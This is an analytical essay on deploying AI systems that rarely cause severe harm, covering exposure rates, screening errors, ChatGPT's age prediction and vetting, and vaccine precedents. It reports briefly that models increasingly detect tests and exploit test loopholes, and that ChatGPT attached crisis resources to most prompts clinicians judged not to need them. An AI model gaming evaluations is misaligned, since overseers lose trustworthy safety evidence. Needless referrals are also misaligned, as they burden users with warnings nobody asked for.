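# Releasing AI systems with rare severe harms to low-risk users under monitoring

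## The decision to release a system that will sometimes cause serious harm

Some AI systems help most of their users but seriously harm a very small number of people, either users or those around them. Vaccines raised this problem before AI did, because they protect millions of people but in rare cases cause a dangerous reaction. Driverless cars now raise it too, as do chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users. Whoever controls such a system, usually its developer and sometimes a regulator, has to decide what to do with it, knowing that releasing it will seriously harm a few people.

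Severe harm here means death, lasting injury or a similarly grave loss, to a user or to someone else, so a single fatal crash counts. Some AI developers reserve the term for much larger harms. Google DeepMind's definition, quoted in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), covers only incidents that significantly harm humanity. It expressly excludes the crash of a self-driving car because fatal crashes already happen regularly. That definition may be sensible for a company planning against catastrophes, but it would exclude nearly all the harms at issue in a decision about a car or a chatbot, which affect one or a few people at a time.

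### Three options

The developer can withhold the system, release it only to some users, or release it broadly while monitoring for harm and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes that choice as "outsized caution" relative to what the model could do. Miles Brundage, who once led policy work at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about GPT-2, rejects this account. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, much as it says it does today. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two accounts apart, because withholding a system initially looks the same as starting a staged release, in which access widens in steps that each depend on what the last one showed.

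OpenAI mentions restricting a system by limiting it to trusted users, confining it to controlled environments, or releasing the tools an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A developer can also limit some functions to certain users. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would loosen its limits on adults, saying the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He conceded in the same announcement, which 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes, that the earlier limits had made the product less useful to many people with no mental health problems. Those people are low-risk users in the sense that the system is unlikely to harm them, though the phrase can also mean people who are unlikely to use the system to harm others. The burden of a restriction falls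 largely on them. The developer also needs a way to tell them apart from other users. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages, which would treat a user as under 18 whenever it could not be confident.

Broad release depends on post-deployment monitoring (collecting and analysing evidence of harm after release) and on being able to act on what it finds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of strategies that includes gradual release, gated access and hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's machines and users reach it over the internet. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer can add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model. Hosting keeps recall possible, because nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,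 are on other people's computers. Even with hosting, changing or withdrawing a model can harm users. 404 Media reported that many ChatGPT users went into crisis when OpenAI changed the model in August 2025.

Every option has drawbacks, and there is no settled procedure for choosing among them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, one risk at a time, and often don't specify how to combine these separate judgments into a decision about the whole system.

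### Why "rare" needs a denominator

A harm is rare relative to some count of opportunities, and the choice of count can change the figure a great deal. OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Gizmodo worked out what this came to: about 560,000 people a week, or 1.8 million of 18 billion weekly messages. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message, although both describe the same week and the same people. An average user sends a little over twenty messages a week on these figures, and one flagged message is enough to put the sender in the count of users. (They are signs of distress in conversations. They are not cases of harm, still less of harm that ChatGPT caused.)

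The weekly percentage does not determine how many people show these signs over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show them every week, to about 29 million, if different people do each week. The higher figure is 52 times the weekly count and equals 3.6% of the 800 million weekly users that Platformer reports.

The general term for the denominator is exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Depending on the harm, it could be measured in users, user-years, conversations or miles. The paper proposes that anyone monitoring AI harms should start from a question whose fixed form always includes the denominator: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happen per period?

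Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots in which they sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. These conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, with the share of bad responses falling from 60% to about a third, even though the number of bad responses rose by two thirds. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

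Laboratory tests usually measure only the chance of a bad output for one particular query, which is a poor guide to similar queries. In an experiment described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a second model reworded harmful queries 25 times, and the rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The number of queries also matters. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the share of sampled answers to a query that show some unwanted behaviour, and looks at the queries where that share is highest. The 99th percentile of that share roughly indicates the worst query among 100, and the 99.99th percentile the worst among 10,000. The billions of queries a product handles will include far more extreme cases than any test of a few thousand, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can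 still appear in use.

### One hundred cases among a hundred million users

Suppose that 100 million people use a system for one year, and that each of them runs a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of severe harm which they would not have suffered without it. The expected number of cases is the exposure multiplied by the risk:

$$100{,}000{,}000 \text{ user-years} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100 \text{ cases}$$

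The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, not a measurement of any product. Its reciprocal, one million, is the number needed to harm, which is how many people must use the system for a year before one extra case is expected.

For any one user this risk is very small, and most people would readily accept it for something they found useful. But the developer sees about two cases a week. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with no cases is $(1-10^{-6})^{10^8}$, or roughly $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. On the day of release, the developer can therefore be practically certain that the system will severely harm somebody, without knowing who it will be.

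A hundred million users is a realistic number. OpenAI says its models reach more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. With a billion users, the same risk per person would mean 1,000 cases a year. Altman once told journalists that "way under 1 percent" of ChatGPT's users had a problematic relationship with it. Rani Molla of Sherwood News replied with a hypothetical: if 0.5% of 700 million weekly users had acutely bad outcomes, that would be 3.5 million people. Her 0.5% is below 1 percent but five thousand times the risk in the example above.

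Counting cases treats them all as equally bad, whereas expected harm accounts for severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) expresses expected harm as the product of how often a system fails when tested, how common the relevant situation is in real use, and how bad each resulting harm is. One hundred deaths and one hundred lasting injuries are the same number of cases but different amounts of expected harm. Expected harm is also an average over possible outcomes, so it can be the same for a hundred separate cases over a year as for a small chance of a great many at once.

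### Harm among users and harm from the system

The hundred cases in the example are attributable harm, meaning they would not have happened without the system. An observer can count only the total harm among users, which includes harm that would have happened to them anyway. The baseline rate is how often the same harm would occur among the same people without the system.

If the baseline is 10 per million per year, 1,000 of the 100 million users would suffer the harm without the system, and 1,100 would suffer it with the system in use. The extra 100 cases may look no different from the rest, so an observer has to estimate them by subtracting the baseline from the total. Overestimating the baseline by 10% would make all of the attributable harm disappear. OpenAI makes a related point about its own figures. It says that mental health symptoms exist in every human society, so any large user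 base will include people who have them, and that a small change in how such rare events are measured can significantly change the reported number.

Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot had acted as his "suicide coach", according to PolitiFact. His death counts as a harm among users whether or not the chatbot caused it. The lawsuit also claims that the chatbot did cause it, and judging that claim requires asking what would have happened without the chatbot. In a single case, that question can't be answered by subtracting a baseline rate of harm.

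Systems can also prevent harm, which complicates the subtraction. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis has to count AI-related harm net of the harm that AI use avoids. Suppose the system in the example also saves 150 of the 1,000 people who would otherwise have been severely harmed. The total among users is now 950, which is below the baseline, so comparing totals makes the system look purely protective. But it has still severely harmed 100 people who would otherwise have been fine. Whether saving the 150 makes up for harming the 100 is a moral question, and using a figure for net harm assumes that it does.

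The example counts only harm to users. Harm to third parties needs a separate count, because a driverless car can hit a pedestrian and a chatbot can help one person injure another. OpenAI makes this distinction in its policies. In a post quoted by Futurism, Altman promised adults more freedom over their own use but said the company would still not allow "things that cause harm to others". OpenAI also says in its statement on teen safety, freedom and privacy that automated systems will monitor for serious misuse and that threats to someone's life may go to human review. Third parties may get no benefit from the system and never agreed to its risks. The number of users is also a poor guide to how many third parties are in danger, because one malicious user can have many victims. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Both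 cases were unclassifiable because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

### The case for release

OpenAI has argued for broad release under the name iterative deployment. Its main argument, in an account of its approach to safety, is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases new systems gradually to a widening group and learns from how people use them. It also argues from experience, reporting after two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and related models that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most.

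Evidence from outside the company supports part of this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. That makes evidence from real use more valuable, but it also weakens any assurance at release that the risk is small. Developers already release models under this kind of uncertainty. In 2025, several of them released models with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The lawyer Jenny Kim made the obvious complaint bluntly, saying in remarks reported by Fortune that OpenAI was "using people like guinea pigs".

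Written out as premises, the standard case for broad release under monitoring is this:

1. The benefits of the system are large.
2. The risk of severe harm to each user is small.
3. If the system causes harm, someone will notice.
4. The developer can correct the system before much more harm occurs.
5. The cases are independent: once the rate is known, harm to one person says nothing about whether another will suffer it.

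Any of the five could be false. The benefits might be large in total but go mostly to people who already had a good substitute. A risk that is small on average might be large for some unidentified users. Harm might go unnoticed because it looks just like what happens to the same people without the system. A correction might come late, or never reach copies that the developer does not control. The cases might also share a cause, so that one faulty update harms thousands of people before anyone can learn from the first case.

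## Who counts as a low-risk user

The standard case for release assumes that the risk to each user is small. If the risk is small only on average, the developer can try to limit the system to low-risk users. The developer then has to decide who counts as low-risk, which can mean unlikely to be harmed by the system or unlikely to use it to harm others.

Whether an AI system is likely to harm a user is a poor guide to whether that user is likely to harm others with it. A grieving sixteen-year-old may be in danger from a chatbot but pose no danger to anyone else, while a healthy, sociable adult may want to use it to break into a hospital's computers. Most safeguards address only one of these risks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, quiet hours that parents can set, and alerts to parents in some high-risk situations, none of which would hinder the hacker.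 Refusing to write attack code does not protect the sixteen-year-old. Proof of age lifts restrictions for adults because the system is assumed to be less likely to harm them, but it does not show how they intend to use it.

### Most cases can come from people at low risk

Even if the developer cares only about harm to users and can identify the vulnerable ones perfectly, excluding them may prevent fewer than half of the cases. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used Down's syndrome to show that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In his figures, mothers aged 40 or over had the highest risk, at 13 or more per thousand births, but they accounted for only 1% of births and 13% of affected babies. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per thousand, but they had 51% of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births.

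Rose used the name "prevention paradox" for the idea that a measure can greatly benefit a population but offer very little to each person who takes part. Other works, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, use the name for a pattern that often leads to this, in which most of the burden of a disease comes from people at low or moderate risk. If most cases arise in a huge low-risk group, preventing them means asking something of many people, nearly all of whom would have been fine anyway.

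The running example of 100 million users and 100 cases a year can be split to show the effect. The split is an assumption.

| Group | Users | Yearly risk per million | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 1 million | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 99 million | about 0.6 | 60 |

Vulnerable users here face about 66 times the risk that other users do. Excluding all vulnerable users still leaves 60 of the 100 cases, all among people the developer had called low-risk.

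Whether this happens depends on two numbers. If a fraction $p$ of users is vulnerable, and their risk is $r$ times everyone else's, their share of the cases is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)}$$

which exceeds one half only when $r$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. With 1% of users vulnerable, they would need more than 99 times the risk of the others. At 200 times the risk they would account for two thirds of the cases, and excluding them would do most of the work. So the paradox isn't a law, and a developer has to check whether it holds for a given harm. It did hold for dementia in a group of people that Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed for 29 years. Most cases arose among people at normal risk, and most of those at high risk never developed dementia.

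Even in the example, exclusion is efficient because it removes 40% of the harm by turning away 1% of users. But a change that halved everyone's risk would prevent 50 cases without turning anyone away. Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy, and thought many diseases needed both. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, sees the choice as a conflict between two moral principles: saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

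Rose also pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead researchers to conclude that it was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke the same amount. Much the same is true of chatbot users who all talk to the same model. A study comparing harmed users with the rest would find earlier illness, loneliness or youth, and could miss a model behavior that raised the risk for all of them. Detecting that behavior would require comparing users with non-users, or one version of the model with another. So even if most of the harmed users were vulnerable, a developer cannot conclude from this that vulnerability was the main cause.

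Stopping there is very tempting. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, because concentrating on the people who seem most likely to benefit is intuitively attractive. This focus is also convenient for a developer, since it leaves the product unchanged for nearly everyone.

It is also unclear what a risk of 0.6 per million means for a particular person. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* raises the question of whether a calculation of someone's individual risk measures any independent quantity. The 0.6 is a rate in a group of 99 million. The same person would have a different figure as a member of a narrower group, such as people who talk to a chatbot for hours at night. Calling a user low-risk therefore partly reflects how little the developer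 knows about them.

### Screening for a rare trait

The example so far assumes that the developer can identify low-risk users perfectly. Suppose instead that one user in 10,000 has a trait that makes the system dangerous to them, and that the developer has a test for it. The test flags 99% of the people who have the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the people who don't (its specificity).

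Among a million users, 100 have the trait, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

About 99 in every 100 alarms are false, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching the one missed person would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 0.99%. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%.

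OpenAI explains in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. False positives also make the company's prevalence figures hard to interpret. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users in a week would produce OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania even if no user had either.

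Among 100 million users, the test would correctly flag 9,900 people and wrongly flag about a million. How much harm this does to the people wrongly flagged depends on how the developer responds. Seeing a crisis line's number at the end of an answer does them almost no harm. Losing features or having to send a company a photo of their passport is a greater burden, and a closed account or a visit from the police can do serious harm. An alarm raises the chance that a user has the trait from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which seems enough to justify a gentle response but far too little to justify a punitive one.

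Gentle responses also lose their value if they come too often. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an independent assessment of the version of ChatGPT for under-18s, included 30 prompts about ADHD that clinicians had judged did not need a crisis resource. ChatGPT offered one for 27 of the 30. It also gave no resource of any kind in about a quarter of the 201 cases where the clinicians thought one was warranted. The testers worried that a teenager who sees constant referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one matters.

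Repeated testing makes false alarms worse. A chatbot developer can run its test every week. If the errors were independent from week to week, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag $1 - 0.99^{52}$, or 41%, of ordinary users at least once a year. If the test wrongly flagged the same people every week, only 1% would be affected, but they would be under suspicion all year.

All of this also applies to searching for users who intend to harm others. That search is harder because someone planning an attack has a reason to look ordinary, so sensitivity measured on people who weren't trying to evade the test will be too high.

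### Sorting by age

Developers already sort users by age on a large scale. OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction model on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI also applies its restrictions for minors when it is unsure of a user's age. These restrictions reduce exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, content promoting extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users under these restrictions in ChatGPT for Teens. Nield reports in *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* that Google also uses age estimation for Gemini, and that people who use ChatGPT without logging in get the under-18 limits by default.

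Screening for minors is easier than screening for a rare trait because many users are minors. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a Decoder article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, or perhaps one user in ten. It also reports that the age-screening system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which is the closest figure to a measured error rate. If the system also misclassified 1% of 900 million adults as minors (an invented figure, since OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates), it would flag 88 million minors correctly and 9 million adults wrongly, so more than nine in ten flags would be right. But it would also miss 12 million minors, despite being a good classifier by ordinary standards.

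Those missed minors mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying that it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed.

Common Sense Media tested the predictor from outside in September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies. The test doesn't yield an error rate, because it covered only a few accounts over one week, and OpenAI's model relies partly on patterns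 that may take longer to appear. But it shows that the system that assigns the safeguards can fail to act on a user's age even when the user has told the chatbot.

ChatGPT's age prediction can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode and objected that getting out of it invaded their privacy. To get out, they have to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the help page in force in late November 2026, says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Adults who would rather not verify can keep using the teen version. A new prediction can also move an account into the teen version after OpenAI has treated it as an adult's.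 In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The help page, however, says that adults whom a new prediction has moved into the teen version can verify at any time, while others have to check whether the option is available to them.

Age may also be the wrong dividing line. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) reviewed documented AI harms and identified five factors that affect how readily a system's behaviour causes injury, including a user's ability to understand what the system is, the ability to stop using it, and the risk that it will replace human company. They judge four of the five to be elevated after 65, more than at any other stage of life, yet nearly all the protective rules they found were written for children. These ratings are judgments drawn from incidents and developmental psychology.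 Without harm rates by age, they can't establish that a 70-year-old is in more danger from a chatbot than a 15-year-old. But they give good reason to doubt that the danger drops sharply at 18, which is the assumption behind safeguards that switch off at that age.

### Vetted access

Developers use a different method, vetting, for users who might harm others. OpenAI reserves the advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for users it has vetted, and the public version refuses requests for them. Age prediction gives most people who register as adults full access unless something suggests they are minors, whereas vetting denies everyone access until they have shown who they are.

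Vetting applicants avoids much of the difficulty of screening for a rare trait, because the developer doesn't have to find a few attackers among hundreds of millions of people. It examines only those who apply, and most of them probably have a legitimate use in mind. But attackers have more reason to apply than most people do, so they could make up a larger share of applicants than of the public. Wrong refusals are likely to fall on people without an institution to vouch for them, such as an independent researcher looking for security flaws. Vetting an organisation also doesn't rule out misuse by one of its employees, or by someone who steals an employee's password. Nor does vetting protect the vetted person, who can have a mental health crisis like anybody else.

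### Users who are hard to classify

**A crisis can change a user's risk within days.** In the running example, the ordinary user's risk of 0.6 per million is an average over a year. Suppose 1% of the 99 million ordinary users each go through a one-week crisis, and all 60 cases happen during those weeks. The risk during a crisis week is then 60 in 990,000, or about 61 per million, which is higher than a vulnerable user's risk over a whole year. Classifying these people as low-risk was correct for the other 51 weeks but wrong during the crisis.

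A system that judges users by their history will tend to react late in such cases. Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts, including one that came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another that came three days after. The testers concluded that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes this. In *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It also told the testers that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive.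 Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, so the delay could explain part of the result, but apparently not all of it.

An alert can also be dangerous. One of the invented teenagers in these tests lived with an abusive father, who might well have received the alert.

**Some users hide the condition that puts them at risk.** One tester, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Another tester posed as a girl who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and presented the same question first as a school project and then as a cooking problem.

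Sorting can encourage this kind of concealment, because some people will stop admitting to an illness if it means losing access to something they value. The test then becomes less sensitive because the developer acted on its results. People who hide their illness count as low-risk users and get the fewest safeguards. Protections that apply to everyone, such as a model that does not endorse any user's delusions, avoid this problem because they don't depend on disclosure.

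**A user who is at low risk and means no harm can still endanger someone else.** Williams and Scurrell list wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, insurance claims decided in batches without individual review, and allegations that an insurer used predictive software to deny elderly patients care. The people operating these systems were presumably healthy adults doing their jobs, who would pass both an age check and vetting for criminal intent. They could cause harm because they had the authority to make decisions about other people based on a system's mistakes. Williams and Scurrell think this authority is greatest in the working years, when users get the least scrutiny. They propose that users do more checking as the stakes of the decision rise, so a police officer would face few obstacles when using a system to draft an email and considerably more when using it to identify a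 suspect.

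## Weighing benefits against rare harms across a population

Sorting users rarely removes all of the harm. In the running example, excluding every vulnerable user still left 60 cases a year among the other 99 million people. The developer therefore has to decide whether the system does enough good to justify the remaining harm. Medicine has a standard approach to this decision, because doctors have long given vaccines to healthy people knowing that a few would be harmed.

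### The calculation

Benefits and harms are both measured against an alternative, so the calculation starts with choosing one. For a driverless taxi, the alternative could be the same trip with a human driver, a bus ride or no trip at all. For a chatbot, it could be a rival chatbot, a talk with a friend, or the same chatbot with a safer design. This choice can determine the result, since a chatbot might be worth $20 a year to a user who would otherwise have none, but only $1 to a user who could switch to a free competitor. The harms have to be measured against the same alternative, because the competitor might have injured some of the same people.

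Next come the benefit and the attributable harm per person, over the same period. Doctors express these as two numbers. One is the number needed to harm (NNH), which is one million users per extra case in the running example. Its counterpart is the number needed to treat (NNT), which is how many people must use the system for it to prevent one case of harm. In the version of the example where the system also saves 150 people from severe harm, this is

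$$\text{NNT} = \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{150} \approx 667{,}000$$

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that nobody can weigh benefits against risks using AI incident databases without also knowing the level of exposure to the systems and how often people report incidents.

The third step is to put benefits and harms on a common scale. Let $b$ be the value of preventing one case and $h$ the badness of causing one. The average gain per user is $b/\text{NNT} - h/\text{NNH}$, which is positive only when

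$$\frac{h}{b} < \frac{\text{NNH}}{\text{NNT}}$$

In the example the right-hand side is 1.5. Given the same data, someone who thinks causing a death is exactly as bad as failing to prevent one will approve of the system, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad will reject it.

Most of an AI system's benefits are much smaller than preventing a severe harm, so analysts often convert benefits and harms to money to compare them. Suppose they value each severe case at $10 million, which is in the range US agencies use for a death. The 100 cases then cost $1 billion a year, or $10 per user, and the system passes if it is worth more than $10 a year to the average user. Nearly any product that people use every day would pass. Many people will find this hard to accept when the harms are deaths and the benefits are small conveniences, and adding up the benefits does not show that anyone could justify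 the policy to a person it kills.

Benefits and harms are also hard to measure reliably in practice. The benefits are spread thinly over many people, and the company that sells the product usually measures them. A threshold of $10 per user is so low that whether the product passes could depend on the wording of a customer survey. The harms are hard to distinguish from the baseline, so a careless analysis will tend to miss them. To check the result, outsiders need the counts of harm and the exposure, and for most AI products they have neither.

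The fourth step is to repeat the calculation for each group. In the earlier split of the example, 1 million vulnerable users suffered 40 of the 100 cases. Whether the system is good for them depends on who receives the benefit:

| Who the 150 prevented cases would have happened to | Net cases prevented among vulnerable users | Net cases prevented among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users in equal proportion | −38.5 | +88.5 |
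| Vulnerable users in half of the cases | +35 | +15 |

The net total is 50 in both rows. In the first, the developer should try to keep vulnerable users away from the system. In the second, excluding them would lower the total by 35 a year, because the people most easily harmed are also the people the system helps most. A developer that has measured only the harm can't tell which row describes its system.

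Finally, the analyst varies the uncertain numbers and checks whether the answer changes. In the example it changes easily, because the 10% error in the baseline that could hide all of the attributable harm is twice the net benefit. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. That is sensible for a researcher, but a developer must still decide whether to release the system.

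### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, in 1998. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself and can become blocked. CDC, the US public health agency, said in July 1999 that this rate was not significantly higher than the rate among infants who received a placebo.

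By then doctors and parents had reported 15 cases after vaccination. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* says that in response, the agency advised doctors in July to postpone using the vaccine, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. Two large investigations followed. CDC used one of them to estimate that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, an NNH of 5,000 to 10,000, according to its *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. In October 1999 CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation and Wyeth took the vaccine off the market.

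RotaShield seems to have caused the extra cases. Some researchers suspected that it only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway, but then vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases later on. Follow-up of one group instead found the same risk in vaccinated and unvaccinated infants from the fourth week.

The withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine is hard to explain by comparing how many children it would have helped and harmed. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. With about 4 million births a year, a vaccine that prevented half of those hospital stays (an assumption) would have prevented one for every 160 babies vaccinated (an NNT of 160), and between 31 and 62 for every case of intussusception it caused. The vaccine also comes out ahead on deaths, though by a smaller margin. Halving rotavirus deaths would have saved 10 to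 20 children a year, while the 400 to 800 extra cases of intussusception would have killed 4 to 8 if 1% were fatal. The decision therefore probably rested on other considerations, such as American hospitals' ability to treat nearly all children with rotavirus, or a belief that injuring a healthy baby is worse than failing to prevent an illness.

The balance was far more one-sided in poorer countries. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, put rotavirus deaths among young children in Africa and Asia at about 500,000 a year, and describe the argument that the vaccine's risk should have been considered small by comparison. A deliberately pessimistic calculation supports this argument. Suppose health workers had vaccinated 100 million infants a year there, roughly everyone born, and every case of intussusception had been fatal for lack of surgery. At CDC's higher estimate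 of the risk, the vaccine would have killed 20,000 children a year. It would have saved more children than it killed if it had prevented more than 4% of rotavirus deaths.

Nobody knew how well the rotavirus vaccine would work in developing countries. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* lists the lack of efficacy data from these countries, along with political and ethical considerations, among the reasons for the vaccine's poor prospects there. The later oral vaccines have been less effective in low-income countries, for reasons researchers do not understand, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). Even so, efficacy there is likely to be well above 4%.

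A bigger uncertainty is how many children would have received RotaShield. Seven years passed before the next rotavirus vaccines became available. If RotaShield had reached one infant in ten during that time and prevented 40% of rotavirus deaths among them, it would have saved about 140,000 children, before subtracting any it killed. If few governments had bought it, the number would be much smaller. So the withdrawal plausibly led to more deaths, but any estimate of how many depends on a guess about how widely the vaccine would have been used. It seems clear that a decision based on American conditions affected which vaccines were available everywhere. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it withdrew a model worldwide because of its effects in one country.

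### The AstraZeneca vaccine

Regulators handled the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine differently, restricting it by age. Its trials had shown no warning signs, with 84 severe adverse events among vaccinated people and 91 in the control group, according to *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis following ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. In early 2021, doctors began to report rare blood clots in vaccinated people, some of them in the veins that drain the brain. *COVID-19, Vaccines, and Thrombotic Events* reports that several European countries suspended the vaccine on 15 March, that the European Medicines Agency cleared it again within days while accepting that it might have caused the clots, and that by 7 April the UK had advised offering people under 30 an alternative.

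Estimating the harm caused by the vaccine required a baseline covering the right length of time. By 4 April, European authorities had received 169 reports of clots in the brain's veins after 34 million doses. *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines* puts the normal rate at 15 cases per million people per year, which would give only about 20 cases in the two weeks after each dose. The paper rightly concludes that there were more clots than expected. But it also gives the rate as 5 per million over four months, which would mean 170 expected cases among 34 million people, and so no excess. Nobody had been at risk for that long, because the vaccination campaign was less than eight weeks old.

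*Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found that people under 50 had about six times their usual risk of a clot in the brain's veins in the second week after vaccination. It found no significant increase in people over 50. The study compared the weeks after vaccination with other periods in the same people's lives, which removes lasting differences between people who accept a vaccine and those who don't.

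*Balancing Benefits and Harms of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that vaccinated people in Lombardy had fewer clots in their veins than unvaccinated people, at 1.8 against 2.7 per 10,000 person-months. These totals hide a possible harm to women under 50, the only group with evidence of extra clots. Among them, the study estimated one extra clot for every 23,207 women vaccinated and one COVID-related outcome prevented for every 3,063, so the vaccine prevented between seven and eight of those outcomes for each clot it caused. That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the first figure runs from about 10,000 to 90,000, and a study that tests many subgroups will occasionally find an apparent harm by chance.

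Comparing deaths makes the vaccine look less favourable for young people. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, an Italian study, divided the COVID deaths that vaccination would prevent over eight months by the deaths it would cause. For people in their twenties the ratio was 0.70 (uncertainty range 0.27 to 2.11), so the researchers could not tell whether the vaccine would save more of them than it would kill. In the other age groups, the benefits largely exceeded the harms.

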